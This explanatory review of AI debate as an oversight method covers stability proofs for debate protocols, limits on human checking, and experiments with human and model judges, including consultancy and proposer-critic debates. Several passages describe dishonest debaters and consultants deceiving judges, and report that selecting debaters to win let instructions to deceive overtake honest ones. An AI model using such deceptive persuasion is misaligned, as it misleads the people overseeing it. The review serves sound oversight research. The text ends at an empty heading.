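Alice gains if Bob's estimates for the parts conflict with the estimate he gave for the whole one round earlier, or if his last estimate conflicts with the person's judgement. In both cases she gains only if she correctly named the direction of his error, and she loses if she named the wrong direction. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise with each level.

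Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 parts that must all be true. One is false, and nobody can find it. The 2018 game required Bob to find an error in Alice's argument. Here he can say that the claim is false but that each part is 99% likely to be true, and Alice has to find an error in his estimates. The estimates are consistent, because he believes that exactly one part is false and has no idea which. Alice will almost certainly choose a true part, where Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing.

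The same tactic also works against a true claim. If all 100 parts are true, a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates, and an honest Alice can again show only that he is one point off. The protocol therefore rewards an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. For the 100 necessary parts, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each part can add up to certainty that the conclusion is wrong. If a claim about a drug rests on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it, *ρ* is only 4.

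Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if Alice has a stable argument and can answer every part, honesty gives her an expected payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) whatever Bob does, where *d* is the number of levels. That is 1/256 for *ρ* = 4 and three levels. They also proved that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her from profiting by lying. This second guarantee holds even if her argument is unstable, so to avoid accepting false conclusions, the protocol will tend to reject an unstable argument even if its conclusion is true.

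The guarantee against lying holds on average over many questions, so Alice could still profit from a lie on some of them. It also depends on a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply to it. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is about a billion for 10 parts and has 90 digits for 99. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error because of how that version defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

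### A majority of 99 papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) handles the same stable arguments with a simpler game. Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice has to list the papers that meet both conditions. Bob can then either show that her argument is too fragile, which makes her lose immediately, or randomly choose one of the papers she listed for closer examination.

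If Alice says that two thirds of the papers, or 66, support a claim that is false, then at most 49 really do, and she is wrong about at least 17. If Bob picks one of her 66 at random, he has about a 1/4 chance of finding a wrong one, even if he knows nothing about which papers are suspect. Ten independent picks would all miss only about 5% of the time.

If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper is enough to overturn her majority. Checking one of the 50 at random might find that paper only 2% of the time, and the only way to be sure is to examine them all. Bob can object that her case is too fragile, and Alice then loses even if all 50 papers are good.

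| Papers Alice counts in favour | Fewest that are wrong if the claim is false | Chance that one pick finds a wrong paper | Sensitivity *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is the *fractional block sensitivity* of Alice's case, which equals *ρ* in prover-estimator debate. Each paper gets a weight, chosen so that any set of papers whose reversal would change the verdict has a total weight of at least 1, and *ρ* is the smallest possible total for all the papers. When Alice counts 66 papers, reversing any 17 of them would change the verdict, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. If every part of an argument must be true, reversing any one part changes the verdict, so each part gets a weight of 1 and *ρ* equals the number of parts.

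Bob picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice is lying, the parts she has wrong must have a total weight of at least 1, because correcting them would change the verdict. Bob therefore picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the total weight of all the parts. The rules set a limit on *ρ* in advance. If the limit is 4, Alice needs 66 papers, because with 65 *ρ* would be slightly above 4.

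Judging even one paper may be too much for a person. In that case, Alice splits the statement that the paper is correct and supports her claim into further parts, and Bob picks one by the same rule. If her original claim was false, each level gives Bob at least a 1 in 4 chance of moving from one false statement to another. After *d* levels, the person judging the final statement catches the lie with a probability of at least 1/4^*d*. Catching a lie reliably therefore takes a small multiple of 4^*d* debates, while checking everything would mean judging 99^*d* statements if each statement is split into 99 parts.

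| Levels | 4^*d* | 99^*d* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 9.5 billion |

With three levels, about 190 debates are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. This greatly reduces the amount of checking, but a single debate is still weak evidence, because a lying Alice may win 63 out of 64. The number of debates needed also grows quickly with depth, and ten levels would take more than a million.

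An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every part and find a split that stays within the limit. If she lies, she risks losing. The paper proves that, for each individual question, following the protocol honestly is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate, and it should make training easier because neither debater's best strategy depends on what the other has learned so far.

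### Why a cleverer protocol would not be cheaper

The same paper proves that no protocol can do much better than *ρ*^*d* if the only way to find out how a person would judge a question is to ask them. Suppose Bob and the judge work together and get answers to *m* of the questions at the bottom. If the sensitivity is at least *ρ* at every level, there is always a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they all changed, and the chance that Bob and the judge see any of them is at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*. Now imagine two worlds that differ only in how people judge the questions in that set. The correct verdicts are opposite, but Bob and the judge will usually see the same answers in both. To be right 95% of the time in either world, they need at least 0.9 × *ρ*^*d* answers, or 58 for three levels with *ρ* = 4.

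This count includes the answers Bob gets by predicting what a person would say. The result is therefore compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge consults a person only once but the debaters may have to work through all 99^*d* statements.

The proof treats human judgement as a *black box*, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers, so it can change one small set of judgements and leave all the others as they were. Much stronger methods are available when a checker can see how a computation works. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover, without an opponent, can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the theorem requires an exact description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the theorem fails when the computation queries a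 black box.

It might still be possible to use some of the structure in human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, studied black boxes that compute simple polynomials, whose values at different points constrain each other. There, a checker with one prover needs to consult the box only once. Human judgements also constrain each other to some extent, since someone who accepts a method in one paper will usually accept it in the next. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves open whether a debate protocol could use constraints like these.

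Chen and colleagues also have a one-prover method that needs only spot checks. It works for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the black box's answers are wrong. They see using one prover as an advantage over debate, which assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Their method requires the whole computation to be laid out in advance, whereas Alice can devise her splits during the debate. Still, their result makes it less clear why a stable argument needs a second debater. In the 99-papers game, Bob calculates some weights and makes a random choice without using any knowledge of the subject.

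In all three protocols, Alice proposes an answer and supports it, while Bob points to an error, estimates probabilities or picks a sample. Most earlier experiments gave both debaters the same job, with opposite answers to defend. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that experimenters try unequal roles, as experiments with a proposer and a critic do. They also recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

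### Which factual claims split up stably

Suppose Halvern had 2,000 houses and none of them drew water through lead pipe. If Alice splits the claim house by house, *ρ* is 2,000, because a single house with lead pipe would make it false. The claim that fewer than one house in ten had lead pipe is much more stable. If Alice says that all 2,000 had no lead pipe and this weaker claim is false, at least 200 of her entries are wrong, and a random check has at least a 1 in 10 chance of finding one. Claims that something never happened, or that someone was the first to do it, are fragile for the same reason as the original Halvern claim. Alice may find a better way to split them, but the proofs don't guarantee that one exists.

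Long chains of steps are a problem even when Alice divides them into small pieces, though a few necessary conditions are not, since *ρ* is never larger than the number of parts. Alice can halve a 1,024-step proof ten times, with *ρ* = 2 at each cut, but these factors multiply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so sampling takes as much work as checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most claims are either precise, like mathematical proofs, or rest on a lot of noisy evidence, like many scientific findings. Debaters could then give computer-checked proofs for the precise parts and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Many factual claims won't divide so neatly. For example, the result of a drug trial can rest both on data from thousands of patients and on one line of the code that analysed it.

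Stability also depends on the rule for combining the parts, which the proofs assume is right. If journals tend to reject studies that find no effect, 66 correct papers could support a false conclusion, and Bob could examine them all without finding an error. Someone also has to choose the 99 papers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true things the judge learns.

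Some well-founded beliefs may not split into checkable parts. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident in an answer even when they can't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's confidence may come from having seen many similar cases, and a debater that learned from data could be in the same position.

Finally, all three protocols take human judgement as the standard of truth for the last small claim. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied what happens when debaters learn from verdicts that are sometimes wrong. They constructed problems on which the best learner makes only *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels need not cause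 many more than *k* mistakes. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may cause fewer mistakes on real questions. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would remove occasional slips, but not errors that most people share.

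## Debates over evidence the judge cannot see

The protocols with proofs all end with a person judging one small claim. Most experiments with real judges have used a simpler setup, in which the judge reads a whole debate about a text that only the debaters can see, then chooses between two answers. These experiments test whether a judge who gets all the evidence from two opposing debaters can still choose the correct answer.

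### How experimenters create the gap

Most of this work uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Experimenters reduce each question to two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The later studies use only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all readers got right with unlimited time, so the answer is in the story but takes careful reading to find. General knowledge is little help because the stories are fiction. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

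As in the Halvern example, a program checks the quotations. Khan and colleagues' version ignores capitalization and punctuation, and labels quotations that don't match as unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations.

### Early trials with people

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hid the story only partly, giving judges 90 seconds with it. They paid 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus of 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, and 10 cents when a judge chose a right one. The judges were 194 online workers, who rotated from task to task between three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both the quotations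 and the arguments.

On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments, so the arguments added nothing to the quotations. In a later survey, workers who said they read the quotations had been more accurate than those who said they didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter of the workers had come to distrust the arguments and ignore them.

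The writers in the previous study had never replied to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also read the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant. When the scoring rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they answered wrongly 13–14% of the time with or without arguments.

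These results are discouraging for debate as a reading aid. They are weaker evidence about how debate works for a judge who cannot read the source at all, since people could answer two thirds of the questions after 90 seconds with the story.

### Skilled debaters and a fully hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely and replaced the hired writers with people, most of whom had competitive debating experience. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers estimated that someone who had read the story could answer about 92.5% of the questions correctly.

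Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. Which passages the judge saw mattered more than how much of the story they saw. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, who had no opponent to produce it. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

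The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at deceiving judges, so an opponent had little deception to expose. When GPT-4 was a consultant, judges were more accurate if it defended the wrong answer (87%) than if it defended the right one (74%).

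Accuracy also makes three of the four conditions look better than they were. Under the study's scoring rule, judges of human debates averaged −0.89. Confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered the averages for the other three conditions to between −1.16 and −1.24. Judges in those conditions would have scored better on average, at −1, if they had answered 50% before hearing any arguments.

Some of the ten-point difference between human debate and consultancy could come from changes in who took part. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed over those months.

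### Choosing the more persuasive argument

Khan and colleagues improved their debates by selecting speeches for persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. With these debaters, model judges reached the 76% accuracy reported earlier, and human judges reached 88%.

The human figures come from 21 judges and 47 questions. The 60% for people who saw no debate comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and right on 94% of those.

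Khan and colleagues then tested whether more persuasive debaters make judges more or less accurate. They made 20 debaters from four models by varying how many drafts each wrote and whether a critic helped revise them, then ran a tournament. Each debater received an Elo rating, the measure of playing strength used in chess. The rating depends only on wins and losses, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

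Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the higher-rated debaters. When each debater faced a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was also more accurate when the debaters were higher-rated. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Selecting persuasive speeches can also make misleading ones more convincing, but in a debate the other side can quote what a misleading speech leaves out.

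Persuasiveness in these debates depended partly on skill with evidence. Within each family of models, stronger debaters used more verified quotations and preferred longer ones. The result may not apply to subjects where winning depends less on quotation. Khan and colleagues also point out that their models' training had encouraged honesty, so a model more willing to deceive might have argued more successfully for the wrong answers.

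Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar pattern when they selected debating instructions over 20 generations for their ability to win. In one run, the correlation between an instruction's rating and the judge's accuracy on test questions was 0.89. That run used only ten questions, and one group of instructions was deliberately inept, which probably strengthened the correlation. In another run, instructions to deceive overtook instructions to argue rationally in the last two generations. Selecting for winning does not reliably favour honest methods, even where it is associated with more accurate verdicts.

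### What happens when the judge can read the source

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these gains depended on hiding the text. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of a difficult science question. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These six covered general knowledge, science, arithmetic, logic, common misconceptions and questions about images.

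Debate beat direct answering mainly on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, but every judge did better on those tasks when it read the article without a debate. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate on these tasks, and the trend was weaker on the others.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of the strongest model judge from 48% to 76%. The same judge reached 92.5% when it had the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap but left the judge more than 16 points short. Debate helped mainly by giving the judge access to a text that the experimenters had withheld.

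Khan and colleagues had also tested debate without an information gap. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, it did worse than the best single-model method on nine. GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on exam questions either. Carro and colleagues interpret results like these as a sign that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

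Extra rounds have not clearly helped in debates between models, though they should if debate worked mainly through the exchange of arguments. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. Extra rounds may matter more when humans debate. Michael and colleagues attributed 25% of the mistaken verdicts in their human debates partly to judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's lies.

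Tasks in which the judge can see the evidence also demand more reasoning from the judge. A judge who can't see a story may need only to recognise that a quoted sentence answers the question, whereas a judge of a logic puzzle has to follow the inference. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own faulty reasoning. The honest debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge did not use that information.

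### What verified quotations can settle

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations help by running debates with quotations only, with arguments only and with both. Model judges were least accurate with arguments only, because a debater defending the wrong answer could more easily make things up. They were most accurate with quotations only. Verified quotations limit the dishonest side to sentences that are in the story, and the story usually has better material for the honest side. Adding arguments gives the dishonest side a chance to explain away the honest side's quotations.

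Kenton and colleagues conclude that a tool for checking quotations probably contributed more than argument to accuracy on QuALITY. They doubt that such a tool would be available in the situations debate is meant for. A model may know something from training without being able to point to a document that proves it.

A debater who can quote from a document can still choose the wrong part of it. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study reached the wrong verdict in 12% of debates. Of those debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67%, the right answer was difficult to show with any quotations in 26%, and it required a large inference beyond the text in 14%. A debate could have more than one of these problems.

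One of Parrish and colleagues' questions is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer describes the masters as bounty hunters. Its defender accurately quotes the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the captives arrived damaged, and argues that bounty hunters would also want them undamaged. The best reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that something is absent.

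A debate can still provide some evidence that a source doesn't mention something. If the story did mention bounty hunters, a capable opponent would have quoted the passage, so the judge can count the missing quotation against the claim. Khan and colleagues instructed debaters to point out such gaps. The inference is weak if the opponent is careless or the source is too long to search. In a consultancy, nobody may be there to point out the gap.

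A verified quotation can also mislead, because a character may be lying or the next sentence may reverse the point. Holland and colleagues note more generally that framing can change how people interpret truthful evidence.

### When a few checks make the judge worse

A program can easily check every quotation, but checking whether a debater's own statements are true is harder. A small experiment in 2026 gave judges a limited number of such checks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three imaginary worlds and 106 questions that required combining several facts about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question over three rounds, and the experimenter ran every debate three times.

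The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It couldn't see the description, but it could send a set number of statements to a checker, another copy of the 70B model that could see it. The checker replied "yes" if the description supported the statement, "no" if the description contradicted it and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

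| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The last row comes from only 39 debates and the others from 318. The larger judge picked the dishonest side about 6 times with no checks and about 28 times with one check. The increases for the smaller judge are less clear and could partly be due to chance.

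Some of the new errors began with a true statement by the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a party had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't say whether anyone had disputed it. The checker should have replied "not addressed" but said "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors were of this kind.

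The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the checker confirmed the statement, the judge took this as support for the debater's answer. About 80% of its new mistakes were of this kind. Confirming a fact should not change the odds if the fact would be in the text whichever answer was right.

A more careful checker would prevent the first kind of error but not the second. In both cases, the judge gave too much weight to a single reply. More checks should reduce the influence of any one reply, which is consistent with the perfect score with 20 checks. The experiment has no score for judges who saw only the questions and answers, so it can't show how much the debates helped. In its sample question, only the right answer included figures, which might have let judges identify it without the debate.

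### Long records that anyone can open

Fact-checkers can usually open the source but may not have time to read it all. Parrish and colleagues' judges were in a similar position, since they had the story but only 90 seconds, and they benefited from quotations but not from arguments. However, the records in the Halvern example run to several hundred pages, and a person skimming them would find far less than one skimming a story. Debaters who find evidence could therefore help such a judge more than they helped Parrish and colleagues' judges.

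Model judges can read much more, so the obvious first step is to give them the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested whether three model judges could detect errors in other models' writing, with and without the source it was supposed to match. On one collection of labelled claims, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it accepts. Chance is 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using the most expensive judge, which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, did not make up for the missing source.

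The judges did not need the full source. In a related test, the most relevant 11% of the text was enough to find 98% as many errors as the whole. A fact-checking system could therefore search the record for relevant passages and show them to the judge without a debate. The experiments with hidden stories don't test this alternative, because their judges saw only what an advocate had chosen.

Opposed debaters might find passages that an ordinary search would miss. In the Halvern example, a search for text resembling the claim would probably find the 1962 council minute before the 1974 health report that refutes the claim. A debater assigned to defeat the claim has a reason to keep looking after finding the minute. Michael and colleagues' results give this idea some support, since judges did better with two opponents than with one adviser who showed them more text. To test it properly, researchers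 would need to give the same judge passages from a neutral search in one condition and passages chosen by opponents in another, then add the arguments separately.

A judge who can see the source can also check a quotation's context. Parrish and colleagues' judges could click on a quotation to see it highlighted in the story. The limited-checking experiment suggests using such checks on disputed points that would change the verdict. Finding one citation accurate gives little reason to trust the rest of a case.

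In a QuALITY debate, the fictional story is the standard of truth, but real sources such as council minutes and health reports can contain errors. Matching a quotation to a public record shows that the record contains those words, but the judge still has to decide whether to believe the record.

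## What changes when the two sides have different jobs

In the hidden-story experiments, the two debaters differed only in the answer they defended. When debaters have different jobs and the judge rules on a single proposed answer, those jobs strongly affect whether the judge more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones.

### Assigned sides

Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy with assigned sides as simulating the worst case for RLHF, where human raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

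Assigning sides can also make consultancy look worse than it is. Suppose a judge believes everything the consultant argues. If the consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead defends the answer it thinks is right, and it is right on 80% of the questions, the judge is right 80% of the time, even though it still accepts every wrong answer it hears.

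*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that researchers should compare debate with an adviser that chooses its own side, even if the adviser may be trying to deceive them. The argument assumes that developers train the adviser to be as convincing as possible. If the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, such an adviser will choose the right answer whatever its motives. If the two cases are equally convincing, a deceptive adviser can choose the wrong answer every time, while assigning its side at random would leave the judge right half the time. Roger replies that nobody should consult an AI on such questions, because a coin toss would do as well, but the judge would have to know that the two cases were equally convincing.

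Roger also thought that open consultancy might sometimes work better than debate. If a question needs a long calculation with an unpredictable result, a debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, since half the time the result will contradict that side. An adviser in open consultancy chooses which side to argue, so it can do the calculation first and then defend the result.

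A reply to Roger's post disputes the starting assumption, arguing that truth may have an advantage in debate that it lacks in consultancy. A non-expert judge who hears only one side may find a bad proof that √3 is rational as convincing as a good proof that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge hears both proofs and can compare them.

Assigning sides can also make a protocol look better than it is, because many models are bad at defending answers they would otherwise mark as wrong. A judge who rarely accepts wrong answers from such a model may accept many more from one that defends them well. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who could not program judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The team dropped the project, mainly because it could not get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

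### Letting one debater choose its answer

Kenton and colleagues studied what happens when a debater chooses its side by sorting debates they had already run. They asked the debater model each question directly and treated whichever debater had defended the model's own answer as the one that had chosen its side. They sorted the consultancies the same way, keeping those in which the consultant had defended the model's own answer.

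In open consultancy, judges usually agreed with the consultant, so their accuracy depended largely on whether the consultant was right. In open debate, judges accepted far fewer wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same in both formats when the judge could see everything, but open consultancy was more accurate when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see.

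Whether consultancy or debate gives higher accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones after open consultancy, and 85% and 45% after open debate. If the model is right on 80% of questions, the judge's accuracy is 80% with consultancy and 79% with debate. If the model is right on only 60%, the accuracies are 65% and 73%. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding false acceptances would prefer debate in both cases.

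Kenton and colleagues sorted old transcripts, so no model in their experiment chose a side in order to win. In a comment on the study, Roger pointed out that it doesn't show whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would still do best by defending what it believes. The opponent also has to attack the answer even when it is plainly right, which gives the judge a reason to reject a correct answer.

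### Two proposers who can both be wrong

In experiments published in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako dropped the requirement that debaters oppose each other. Two copies of a model each wrote a solution to a problem and defended it, and a weaker judge could accept both, one or neither. Across 16 conditions, including some with a single proposer and a critic, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 and better in one.

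The worst result came from coding problems, with GPT-5-mini as debater and GPT-5-nano as judge. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% after two separate consultancies and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were correct 62% of the time after consultancies and 11% after debates. Elasky and Nakasako thought that the judge, seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections, concluded that at least one must be right.

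The high rate of false acceptance may instead be due to errors in the benchmark, which Elasky and colleagues blamed in their later paper. One task asked for a series covering every day from 1 to 10 January inclusive. Both debaters produced ten entries and the judge accepted them, but the test required nine, so the experiment recorded a false acceptance even though the judge was right. An audit flagged problems in 646 of the original benchmark's 1,140 tasks. The February experiments had used a partly corrected version, so it isn't clear how much of the 90% was real.

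### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues then tested proposer-critic debate on problems with more reliable marking. The critic first agreed or disagreed with the proposer's answer, and after that neither could switch sides. Both wrote two rounds of speeches without seeing the other's speech from the same round. The judge, who could see the problem and the answer, then said whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the same proposer defended the same answer without a critic.

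The code problems were 976 programming competition tasks, and a program counted as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests. The logic problems were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and must produce an output grid that is correct in every cell.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
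|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and they consider the lower figure more reliable. The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a gain of five points.

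### One pairing worked through

The Claude pairing shows where a gain like this comes from. Opus 4.6 solved 72 of 119 puzzles and got 47 wrong. The paper reports the judge's errors as shares of all its verdicts, which convert to these counts:

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers accepted (of 47) | Right answers rejected (of 72) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 19 | 25 | 0.62 |
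| The answer and the proposer's defence (consultancy) | 33 | 3 | 0.62 |
| The answer and the critic's opening | 23 | 1 | 0.76 |
| The full debate | 22 | 1 | 0.77 |

When the judge, Opus 4.5, saw only the answer, it tried to work out the rule itself, often failed, and rejected 25 right answers. Adding the proposer's defence nearly eliminated those errors but led the judge to accept 14 more wrong answers. These changes offset each other, so macro-F1 stayed at 0.62. Adding the critic's opening kept the judge from rejecting right answers and reversed most of the increase in wrong answers accepted.

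Debate therefore led to fewer false acceptances than consultancy, but not fewer than showing the judge only the answer. After a full debate, the judge accepted 22 of the 47 wrong answers, close to the 24 that the critic had endorsed. The critic had also objected to two of the 72 right answers.

The other two successful pairings also had fewer false acceptances with debate than with consultancy. For Gemini, they fell from 22 to 10 of the 45 wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pairing, they fell from about 61% of the wrong answers to about 33%, and debate also did much better than the bare answer. Across the three pairings, Elasky and colleagues report reductions of 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all verdicts, which correspond to 23 to 28 points as a share of the wrong answers. False rejections barely changed, so accuracy also rose, by 7 to 11 points, and the gains do not depend on using macro-F1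 as the measure.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

The test of the first condition compares the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who sees only the answer. In the Claude pairing, the critic scored about 0.74 and the judge 0.62, so the judge could gain from listening to the critic. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pairing was better by only 0.7 points. The debater solved more problems than the judge in all five pairings, so solving ability would not have predicted these differences. Every debater was also better at checking answers than at producing them, including in the two pairings where debate failed.

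For the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any of its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. The judges in the three successful pairings did so in 91–100% of the sampled debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of full debates, and in 16% of cases where it saw only the critic's opening. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less when a critic was present. Both of these judges tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

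In one successful debate, the task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program reported failure only when *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked and accepted the program. After the critic explained the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, a case neither debater had tested. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected it.

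The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, accepted a faulty program with 99% confidence. The proposer's program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic said so in its last speech. The judge then wrote a table stating that the program handled zero as a special case, though the program contained no such step.

Checking can go wrong too. In another code debate, both debaters correctly said that the program worked, but the Qwen judge rejected it because of a bug that the previous line of code already prevented. Critics also objected to correct answers in 3.0–10.7% of the code debates and 0.8–1.7% of the logic debates. In one puzzle, a Claude critic worked out the correct rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, and kept insisting it was a 7 after the proposer quoted the grid back.

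These conditions fit the five pairings, but five is a small sample. Both conditions held or failed together in every pairing, so the data can't show whether a good critic would help a judge who doesn't check, or whether a careful judge would gain from a critic no better than itself. Both failures were also on code, where the only success came from the strongest models. No human checked the scoring of the judges' behaviour. All five pairings used models from the same developer, so a critic and judge may have had blind spots in common that models from different developers would not share.

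Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a second copy of the 122B debater model. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the better judge scored higher after consultancy but about the same after debate. Simplifying the judge's instructions as well cut the gain to 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The first condition predicts this, since a judge that can already spot most wrong answers has less to learn from a critic.

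Adding a second consultant did not have the same effect. On the code problems, having two consultants each defend their own solution gave the larger Qwen pairing no significant gain over one consultant and made the smaller pairing worse. The judge needed someone to examine the answer, whereas the second consultant only argued for another solution.

### The value of rebuttals

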